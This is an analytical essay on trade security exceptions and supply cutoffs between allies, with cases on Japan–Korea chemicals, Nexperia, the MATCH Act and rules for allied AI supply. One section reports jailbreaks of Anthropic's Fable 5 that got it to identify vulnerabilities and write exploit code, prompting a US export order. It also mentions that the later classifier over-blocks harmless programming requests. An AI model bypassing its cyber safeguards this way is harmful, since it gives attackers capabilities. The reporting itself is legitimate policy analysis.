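| April 2026 | Taxes the full value of goods, not only their metal content | Package still suspended |
| August 2026 | 50% on metal goods, 25% on many derived products | Suspends the package with no end date |

*United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* (White & Case, 2026) describes the April change, which also removed hundreds of products from the tariffs. *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs* (Hawkins, 2026) gives the rates that applied by July.

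World Trade Scanner reports that at the Committee on Safeguards on 27 April 2026, the United States maintained that its tariffs rested on the security exception, so partners had no basis for requesting consultations or proposing to suspend concessions. India replied that the tariffs looked like safeguards.

### What the security exception allows

Article XXI of the GATT lets each member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets members withhold any information whose disclosure they consider contrary to those interests.

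The first dispute over GATT's security exception concerned export controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American licensing discriminated against it, and the GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one. The British delegate argued that every country must be the final judge of its own security. Governments seldom pressed such disputes over the next seven decades, and no GATT or WTO panel ruled in that time on how much of the exception a government may judge for itself.

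The WTO's first ruling on a security exception came from a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From 2016, Russia blocked much of the Ukrainian road and rail traffic crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security claim. In April 2019, the panel ruled in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* that it could review some parts of such a claim, but it left others largely to the state making it.

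1. The panel itself decides whether there was a war or an emergency in international relations. An ordinary political or economic quarrel does not count.
2. The government defines its own essential security interests, but has to do so in good faith and describe them well enough for others to see that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
3. The government chooses its own measures, as long as they are plausible as protection for those interests.

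Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The plausibility test is weak, but a government can fail it. In 2020 a panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar and then declined to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and accepted some of the measures, but it found no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute piracy.

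On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the American tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of both metals, which the panels did not consider grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. Twelve days later, another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It accepted that events in Hong Kong troubled the United States, but did not find that relations had come close to breaking down.

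Panels found both the American tariffs and the partners' quick retaliation unlawful. They ruled against China's duties on American goods in August 2023 and against Türkiye that December. The Agreement on Safeguards does not cover measures that a government takes under other parts of the GATT, and the panels found that the United States had taken its tariffs under Article XXI. None of these rulings took effect, because the losing governments appealed to an Appellate Body with no members. If they had, a government restricting trade could have determined, by its choice of legal ground, whether its partners could respond at once or had to spend years in litigation.

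The United States rejects the reasoning of the 2019 and 2022 panels. It holds that "which it considers" governs the whole provision, so a panel can only note that a government has invoked it. It adds that an injured partner may still bring a *non-violation* complaint, which claims that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it had reason to expect. Such a complaint can lead to an award authorising rebalancing, but not to an order to withdraw the measure. A good argument for this view is that allied governments do not share enough intelligence with trade judges for them to second-guess a threat. But the view also allows a government to protect any industry indefinitely by calling the protection a security measure.

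### Countermeasures that the EU adopted and suspended

The EU's second round of retaliation has not yet cost American exporters anything. The EU suspended its 2018 and 2020 duties when the quota arrangement began in January 2022, and EUbusiness reports an estimate that a later extension of the truce would save EU metal exporters about €1.5 billion a year. EUROFER's steel industry statement, *Extension of suspension of tariffs is positive outcome in EU-US dispute*, welcomed an extension to 31 March 2025. After new American tariffs in March 2025, the EU adopted more duties but postponed all of them, eventually until 6 August, according to IBFD's *EU Suspends Retaliatory Tariffs for Goods from US Until 6 August 2025* (2025).

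On 24 July 2025 the EU merged these measures into one package, which covers €93 billion of imports from the United States and restricts €95 million of exports there (European Commission, *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States*, 2026). Three days later the two sides reached a political agreement at Turnberry in Scotland, and the Commission suspended the package for six months before any duty applied. It renewed the suspension in February 2026. A regulation of 30 July then extended the suspension from 7 August with no end date.

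The package remains available. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1893* (2026) still calls the American tariffs safeguards, maintains that they are incompatible with WTO rules, and allows for further action if the EU's interests require it. But now that the six-month renewals have ended, the duties no longer start automatically if the Commission fails to act. It has to act to impose them, and can do nothing if it wants to avoid a quarrel.

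The old arrangement, under which the EU had suspended counter-tariffs on €93 billion of US goods, was tested in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to annex Greenland. The suspension was due to expire on 7 February. Trump dropped the threat, and the Commission then proposed extending the suspension by six months, as Bloomberg Government's *EU to Suspend Planned Counter Tariffs on €93 Billion of US Goods* (2026) reports. The Commission's spokesman credited diplomatic and political means. The approaching expiry may have helped, but the European Parliament had also postponed its vote on the tariff cuts promised to the United States, and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

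The EU has since attached conditions to its tariff cuts. European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* (2026) describes the law that carries them out. The cuts end on 31 December 2029 unless the EU renews them. The Commission may suspend them earlier if the United States still charges more than 15% on products made from EU steel and aluminium on 31 December 2026. This condition depends on a published tariff rate, so neither side can easily misread whether the United States has met it. The United States would not meet it at the general rate of 25% that Hawkins reported in July.

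Meanwhile the harm continues, with EU steel exports to the United States down by a third since July 2025, according to an industry group quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs* (2026). On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under Section 301. The Commission answered that the agreed 15% ceiling must hold for existing and new duties combined, and that it would continue talks, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). At the start of December the package was still suspended, and Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) left open whether the EU would use it.

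Supporters of restraint can point out that the EU avoided a wider trade war with a country it depends on for defence. Critics can answer that the threat deters less each time the EU postpones it. The deterrence formula supports the critics on one point, since a penalty that is never imposed does not raise the expected loss from a breach. Still, the EU knew what the United States was doing when it accepted a bad bargain, so the episode shows the effect of unequal power, not of doubtful evidence.

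### Security claims over chips

A chip supplier could not use a safeguard to keep accelerators at home, because safeguards restrict imports. It could instead turn to GATT Article XI, which permits temporary export restrictions to relieve a critical shortage of essential products, or to Article XX, which covers goods in short supply on condition that all members remain entitled to an equitable share of the international supply. That condition is a useful principle for allies in a chip shortage. Both articles require the supplier to show that the shortage is real.

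The security exception requires less than a safeguard clause, and governments usually defend chip controls under it. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about the chip controls the United States had imposed that October. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement, and the case has never reached a panel. Japan also cited security for its 2019 controls on chip chemicals bound for South Korea. Both countries have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The 2022 WTO rulings would not settle a case over chip controls, because they depended on whether there was an emergency. A government could instead argue that advanced chips indirectly supply a foreign military, and that argument does not require an emergency.

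Few governments would call an ally's army a threat, so a supplier that invokes a security exception against an ally is more likely to claim that chips sent there will leak to someone else. The claim may be genuine, even if the only evidence is a single intelligence report that the supplier will not share. It may also suit the supplier when its own companies are short of chips. An agreement that accepts every such claim without review or consequences for the supplier has the same weakness as an escape clause that members can invoke freely.

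Review alone is unlikely to solve this. Suppose a false claim is worth 1 to A, and a panel that checks only for plausibility rejects one false claim in five. The penalty after a rejection would have to exceed 5 to deter false claims. Another option is the American idea of compensation without a finding of fault. If B may withhold something worth 1.5 to A after any security claim, true or false, A loses by making a false claim but will still act against a danger it values at 20. The panel then never needs to see the intelligence behind the claim.

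Governments with honest security concerns would also owe compensation, and many would refuse on principle to compensate anyone for protecting their own security. Compensation would also have to continue for as long as the restriction lasts, because security controls, unlike safeguards, have no end date and often stay in place for years. This approach works only if B can withhold something A values.

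An agreement could base B's right to respond on how many chips A withholds and for how long, whichever exception A cites. That would at least avoid the dispute, running since 2018, over what to call such restrictions. A's reason would still affect how the allies treat each other. A supplier that announces a security hold in advance, names the buyers concerned and keeps shipping to everyone else gives its partner far less cause for suspicion than one that cites security only after the customs count shows a shortfall.

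## Cutoffs and threatened cutoffs in chips and AI

Governments have already cited security to restrict chips and AI services that their partners depend on. Japan tightened exports of chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and China blocked chips made by the Dutch company Nexperia in 2025. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two AI models. Congress is now considering a bill that would override Dutch and Japanese rules on chip-making tools. In most of these disputes, the two sides disagreed about much more than the facts.

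### Japan and South Korea, 2019–23

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans who had been forced labourers under Japanese colonial rule. Japan holds that a 1965 treaty settled all such claims, so it treated the ruling as a breach. It proposed arbitration under the treaty, but Seoul did not accept. Japan's trade ministry also complained that regular talks between the two countries' export licensing officials had lapsed about three years earlier, and it spoke of "inappropriate incidents" involving exports to South Korea but refused to describe them.

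Japan's trade ministry concluded that it could no longer trust South Korea, and on 1 July 2019 it announced tighter export controls on three materials: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans silicon wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible displays). The trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, listed the unresolved labour dispute among the reasons for the loss of trust, but the government denied that the controls were retaliation. Politicians and the Japanese press suggested that hydrogen fluoride might be leaking to North Korea, but Japan never published evidence of this.

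South Korea recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods between 2015 and March 2019. In Japan this looked like proof of weak controls, while Seoul presented it as proof that its inspectors were catching offenders, and added that none of the cases involved Japanese hydrogen fluoride going to a country under UN sanctions. The count could not settle the argument, because detected violations rise both when there are more violations and when inspectors get better at finding them.

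The first response took effect on 4 July, three days after the announcement. Exports were still allowed, but Japanese exporters lost their general licences for the three materials and had to apply for a licence for each shipment, with reviews of up to 90 days. South Korea bought more than 90% of its imported photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Seoul saw the controls as punishment for the court ruling, and the dispute soon spread beyond chemicals.

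| Date | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Removes South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations | Announces that it will leave a pact on sharing military intelligence |
| September 2019 | Defends its controls as a security measure | Complains to the WTO and takes Japan off its own trusted list |
| 22 November 2019 | Agrees to resume talks on export controls | Keeps the pact, hours before it would have expired, and pauses the WTO case |
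| June–July 2020 | Keeps the controls | Revives the case, and the WTO sets up a panel |
| March 2023 | Lifts the controls on the three materials | Withdraws the case and fully restores the pact |
| April–July 2023 | Puts South Korea back on its trusted list in July | Puts Japan back on its own list in April |

South Korea had no chip material of its own whose loss would have hurt Japan as much, so it moved to leave the two countries' intelligence-sharing pact instead. The United States valued the pact for tracking North Korean missiles and pressed South Korea to stay in. As the pact neared expiry in November 2019, South Korea and Japan reached a truce, but Japan's export controls remained in place.

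Supply resumed long before relations returned to normal. Japan approved its first photoresist shipment in early August 2019, about five weeks after the controls began, and eased the rules for that material in December. Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to stop production. The controls lasted until 23 March 2023, nearly 15 quarters. That is about five times as long as the three-quarter suspension that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier calculation.

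Japan lifted its restrictions on the chemicals after South Korea's government, under a new president, proposed on 6 March 2023 to compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation. Japan said it lifted them because South Korea's export controls had improved. But Seoul had announced most of those improvements by May 2020, and Japan kept the restrictions in place then. The timing suggests that the labour dispute mattered more than the chemicals, though Japan may also have had a security concern.

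Japanese suppliers bore much of the lasting cost. South Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2022, as chipmakers turned to domestic and other foreign producers. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes, and South Korean tourists avoided Japan. The punishment arithmetic omits such lasting losses.

### Nexperia, from autumn 2025

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it, and a plant in Dongguan, China, packages about 70% of its output. In 2025 Dutch officials came to believe that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe. Managers also told a Dutch court that he had made Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed from another company he controlled.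 Wingtech denied wrongdoing.

On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which brought in Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was already listed. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that no minister had used before, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. The court suspended Zhang in the following days.

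Beijing saw the Dutch order as expropriation under American pressure. Karremans denied that Washington had any part in the decision, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the blacklist. China's view therefore had some basis, even if the Dutch had reasons of their own. On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government announced its order, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting.

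The company's Chinese unit then told its staff that they need not follow instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen. In late October the headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit was not paying for them. Carmakers kept little stock of such cheap parts and had to test and approve any replacements. Honda halted a plant in Mexico on 28 October, 24 days after China's ban, and cut production in the United States and Canada. Honda later put the cost at about ¥150 billion in operating profit for the year.

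Relief came from a bargain over other matters. After President Trump and President Xi met on 30 October, Washington suspended its new blacklist rule for a year and China began to exempt civilian shipments. Chips were reaching carmakers again by the second week of November, about five weeks after the ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. The Dutch and Chinese halves were still operating separately then, and the Chinese plant was looking for wafers in China.

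China is not an ally of the Netherlands, and neither had promised the other a supply of diodes, so the case is weak evidence of how patient allies would be. It is better evidence that a shortage of a part worth a few cents can stop a car plant within a month, which leaves governments little time to find out what happened. It also suggests that when two governments make decisions one day apart, a third can see them as a single plan, whether or not they were coordinated.

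### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Within days, people reported *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

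Accounts differ on which report alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points to one from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) notes that the order followed a jailbreak that a well-known figure posted on X on 10 June.

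On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department, judging the risk serious enough for an immediate order, told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

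*Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, by the CADE Project, points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Observers abroad would have seen a worldwide outage, and only the text of the order revealed that it targeted foreigners.

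The order treated allies and adversaries alike. British officials counted as foreign nationals just as Chinese officials did, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Pax Silica had no procedure for allied governments to object. The Netherlands and Germany still joined that initiative the same month, which may mean that they saw the order as a dispute between Washington and one company.

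Over the next two weeks Anthropic, Amazon and government testers reviewed the evidence. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

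In exchange, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with the company ["to analyze and approve Fable 5"].

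The controls lasted 18 days, and neither side has published an estimate of what they cost. Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had an alternative. The order has ended, but the new classifier still blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The alarm was correct if it was meant to indicate a bypass. Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company also says that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. If so, researchers will find them in safe and unsafe models alike, so finding one is hardly evidence of danger.

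Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, having confidentially filed to sell shares to the public the month before. Its report that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" is the company's account of their view. The government may have had intelligence it could not share, and publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. The government can also defend acting on weak evidence. If leaving a truly dangerous flaw open would do 50 times as much harm as 18 days without the models, a suspension is justified whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2%. This argument supports a pause for testing, but it does not explain why the order covered only foreigners, when an American could have used the same bypass.

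AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. That history makes some critics suspect the motive for the order. But OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which suggests a wider worry about such models. The lifting of the order doesn't show whether the original alarm was justified, because the government would have lifted it either if it had found the alarm false or if it believed the new classifier had removed the danger.

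Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each one on

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack,
- how easily others could find it.

A scale like this could separate serious cases from trivial ones better than knowing only that a bypass occurred. But the companies that write the scale would also be judged by it, and foreign governments have no stated role in it.

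### Chip-making tools and the MATCH Act

The longest-running of these disputes concerns lithography and other chip-making machines that Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China. Nobody disputes the main facts. Customers in China accounted for about 30% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, and ASML also services machines it has sold there. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own export controls in 2023 after American pressure, and the Dutch have since tightened theirs several times. Both countries still allow some sales and services that Washington wants stopped.

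American sponsors of tighter rules believe that looser allied controls help the Chinese military and penalise American toolmakers. Senator Pete Ricketts called existing controls a "patchwork" that Beijing easily evades, and complained that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answers that European controls work and that nothing is leaking. The Dutch never promised to match American rules, so failing to match them is not a breach.

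Washington's earlier measures were mostly diplomatic. In December 2024 it extended its controls to many foreign-made tools that rely on American technology, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. In April 2026 four U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which would replace this discretion with a timetable of steps.

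1. The Commerce and State Departments begin talks with allied supplier countries at once, and within 60 days they list the equipment and the Chinese plants that the act covers.
2. Within 90 days they brief Congress on the talks and on positive incentives that might persuade allies.
3. Within 150 days they certify, for each ally, either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
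4. Where diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that ally's equipment, either directly or by restricting essential components, and must require licences for servicing, which it would normally refuse.

The departments may extend the 150 days once, by up to 90, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply, so an ally has at most 240 days. Like the graduated rules that the theory favours, the bill gives notice, puts talks first and accepts equivalent measures in place of identical ones.

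The bill's later clauses are less balanced. If an ally adopts matching controls, the Commerce Secretary may lift the American ones but does not have to. If the ally then materially weakens its controls, the Secretary must reimpose the American ones within 60 days. American officials alone judge whether an ally's controls match and whether it has weakened them. The bill also covers foreign products with any American content, so few advanced machines would escape it.

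The service ban may hurt China more than the ban on sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to maintain the machines, and that some experts think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without that staff. If that is right, the machines ASML has already sold would lose much of their value to their owners, and China would have a reason to retaliate against the Netherlands instead of the United States.

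The Dutch first tried to reassure Congress. They joined Pax Silica in June partly to persuade it that they were a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). This had little visible effect. By late November Congress was negotiating to attach the Match Act to the annual defence bill, which it rarely fails to pass. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the proposal went "way too far" and that, if it passed, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

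On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch against the US MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers, where Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him via Politico. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels for a trade confrontation, though the EU has adopted no countermeasure. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress.

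Congress had not voted on the bill by 8 December. Darroch expected a vote later that month, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

No shipment between allies has stopped, so nothing needs restoring yet, but the threat still does harm. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, and the bank JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Advance notice also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines, so the bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent it.

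IO+ reports that a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of its chips to China has strengthened calls for tighter controls. The controversy does not involve Dutch conduct. Evidence that an American company's chips leaked is of little use in judging whether Dutch licensing works, but it can raise suspicion of every exporter.

### Triggers, durations and repairs

The table compares the four disputes. "First relief" means the first renewed supply or access, even if partial.

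| | Japan–South Korea | Nexperia | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A court ruling, and undisclosed export incidents | A Dutch order over a Chinese-owned company | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Lawful Dutch and Japanese trade with China |
| **Notice of first restriction** | 3 days | None | None | 150 days or more after enactment |
| **First relief** | About 5 weeks | About 5 weeks | 14 days | No interruption so far |
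| **End of the restriction** | 3 years 8 months for the materials, 4 years for trade status | Exemptions within weeks, but the company still split in February 2026 | 18 days | Undecided |
| **Main cost** | Lost sales for Japanese suppliers | Halted car production | Loss of two models worldwide | Lower expected sales for ASML |

The dispute over the American order against Anthropic comes closest to a misreading, but even there both sides agree that the bypass existed and disagree about how much it mattered. China may have misjudged Dutch motives over Nexperia, but each government also wanted control of the company's production. Japan's claim about South Korean exports may have been an error, a pretext or a sound judgement, and outsiders cannot tell because Japan kept its evidence private. In the dispute over chip-making tools, the facts are public and the allies disagree about what the rules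 should be. Better monitoring would have helped most in the Anthropic dispute and hardly at all in the one over chip-making tools.

None of the four disputes began with a short delivery like the one in the example, where B's customs officers count 80,000 accelerators. Governments acted on a court ruling, a company's management, a software flaw and a difference between licensing policies. The example could still be realistic, because a shortfall that officials explain over the telephone never reaches the newspapers. For the same reason, the record of public disputes cannot show how often allies misread one another's deliveries, or how often they quietly sort out the mistake.

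Access to the AI models returned fastest, perhaps partly because the complaint was specific, both sides could test it, and a technical change could address it. It may also have helped that the restriction hurt American customers. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreigners would have lost access, and Washington would have felt less pressure to finish the review. In the Japanese case, the chemicals issue became tied to a labour dispute, a trade list and an intelligence pact, so solving one no longer settled the others.

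Yet the difference in speed has simpler explanations. Washington was dealing with a company under its own jurisdiction and could lift its order alone, whereas Japan wanted something that a South Korean government could deliver only by accepting political damage at home. Relief for Nexperia's customers depended on a summit about much larger matters, and it came as quickly as the first Japanese licences did, although the conflict over Nexperia was at least as bitter. In both cases shipments resumed long before the dispute ended, so the length of a dispute is a poor measure of how long buyers go without supplies.

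The size of a buyer's stocks determines how much time there is to investigate. South Korean chipmakers had enough material to last until the first licences arrived, while Honda ran out of diodes in under four weeks. A user of an AI model has no stock, but may be able to switch to another model the same day.

There are only four cases, and they differ in their parties, goods and politics, so any of these features could be the one that mattered, or none of them. All four are also disputes that grew large enough to attract attention. A fair test would compare them with similar alarms that governments checked and dropped, but nobody has collected those.

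## A response rule for allied AI supply agreements, and the objections to it

Allies now bargain constantly over AI supply, but mostly over who gets chips and models, and much less over what a buyer may do if they don't arrive. In October 2025 the United States announced trade frameworks with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, and similar arrangements with Japan and South Korea. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that many were nonbinding and that formal contracts had yet to follow. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Europe could have negotiated guaranteed early access to the strongest American models. Instead the EU obtained Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after a first group of American organisations.

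When the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed exempting a few "trusted partners" (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The United States then lifted the order for everyone, which removed the immediate reason for an exemption. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

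In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that importing governments sign long-term framework agreements with AI developers, which would set guarantees and conditions for contracts with local firms. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which Leicht wrote with three co-authors, covers the exporter's half of the plan and relies on coordination, diplomacy and financing. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a sanction. Under its proposed Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Because that sanction is a cutoff, a partner with doubtful evidence of a breach would need a milder one.

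### Nine clauses

The rule below is an inference from the theory, experiments and cases described above. No government has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It requires a numerical promise, such as 100,000 accelerators a quarter, because nobody can measure a shortfall against a promise to "endeavor".

1. A partner that sees a shortfall sends its evidence to the supplier and withholds nothing, and the supplier has 15 days to explain itself with documents. Laboratory players mostly ignored accidents once they knew what a partner had intended. Notice also lets a supplier accept a response without retaliating, which it can do only if it knows that it fell short. The figure of 15 days is a judgement. Japan gave South Korea three days, and Honda ran out of Nexperia's diodes in 24.

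2. Officials from both countries establish the facts together, or an accredited auditor does so where order books are secret. Park's model supplies the reason, since shared findings free the partners from having to choose punishments that keep the accuser honest. The Gulf offers a partial precedent. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the Emirati company G42 and its American partners are exploring a "common operating picture" for managing deployments of advanced technology. The planned Silicon Highway platform could add shipment data, but Bureaucracy Times raises unsettled questions about who may see the data and how anyone corrects errors.

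3. Nobody withholds anything until two signals that err independently agree. This clause has the best support, since requiring two signals left honest partners best off in the earlier calculation. It also catches fewer breaches, so the response has to be larger.

4. The response has a cap, which the partners derive from the supplier's gain and the chance of catching it. Severity beyond that point adds to the cost of false alarms without preventing further breaches, at least among partners who calculate.

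5. Measures that a partner can undo come first. Each government could leave a deposit with a neutral bank, which the other could freeze and later draw on. Money moves value from the culprit to the victim, as the theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin recommends, and a mistaken payment can go back. Holding back chemicals comes last, because a plant without photoresist ships nothing to anybody, including the partner that is complaining. Park observes that governments rarely pay one another for breaches, though the United States did pay Brazil over cotton.

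6. Every response starts by itself after a finding and ends on a fixed date, unless a new finding renews it. A short, one-sided punishment was the best one in Park's model when false alarms were rare. Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea had no end date and lasted nearly 15 quarters.

7. A supplier in a declared emergency may withhold chips, but it pays a set price and delivers them later. The models of escape clauses agree that an exception without a price is worthless. Beshkar (2016) adds that an escape clause makes the buyer's rights depend on circumstances, which can open the door to disputes when nobody can easily verify them. A price reduces how much the partners need to verify.

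8. Security claims follow a separate, faster track.

9. A complete cutoff requires an outside panel to find a deliberate and repeated breach. Permanent punishment after one signal did badly both in the earlier model and in the Harvard experiments. Choosing the panel would be awkward, since nearly every government that could supply a member buys accelerators from the same American designers.

The security track needs the most detail, and the main evidence for it is a single case. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the June 2026 order against Anthropic to the jailbreak and to concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase that could cover most advanced AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order cut off even cyber defenders in partner countries. The law firm Spencer Fane found that such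 interventions had no clear place in existing regulation and no transparent process. The administration later wrote a framework for model access but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Even American companies are unsure about the separate "trusted partner" programme for early access to models, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

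Under the separate track, a supplier could put a hold on supplies immediately in response to a security threat, without showing its intelligence. It would have to name the goods and users concerned, and keep supplying allied agencies on a list both sides had agreed beforehand. The hold would lapse after 30 days unless a minister renewed it, and the supplier would owe compensation whatever its reasons. Governments would resist the compensation requirement, but without it a ministry could hold back goods because of a shortage at home and claim a security threat.

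### Sizing the response by gain or by harm

Suppose A gains $5,000 on each of the 20,000 accelerators it diverts, because its own companies pay more in a shortage. B loses $3,000 on each one through idle buildings and late projects. In total, A gains $100 million and B loses $60 million.

Under the WTO's equivalence standard, B could impose a loss of $60 million. But with δ = 0.95, d = 60% and p = 5%, the formula for L gives 100/(0.95 × 0.55), or about $191 million, as the smallest loss that deters A. A $60 million loss adds only $31 million to the expected cost of a hidden diversion, which leaves A $69 million ahead.

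The WTO standard has some merit. Schwartz and Sykes, in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, value its limit on sanctions because it leaves room for efficient breach. In the chip example, both sides would gain if A kept the accelerators and paid B, say, $80 million.

A supplier that hides a diversion pays no compensation if the signal misses it. Compensation is therefore better suited to announced shortfalls than to hidden ones, which are better handled with a penalty that is larger when detection is less likely.

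An agreement with both an escape clause and a penalty for hidden diversion must price the clause above $100 million, or A would declare an emergency in every ordinary quarter. The price must also be below the expected cost of concealment, or A would hide its genuine emergencies. At the minimum penalty of $191 million, a hidden diversion costs A exactly $100 million on average, so no price meets both conditions. Bown (2002) asks why governments break trade rules when they could use legal safeguards. A supplier in this position would do so because the legal route cost more.

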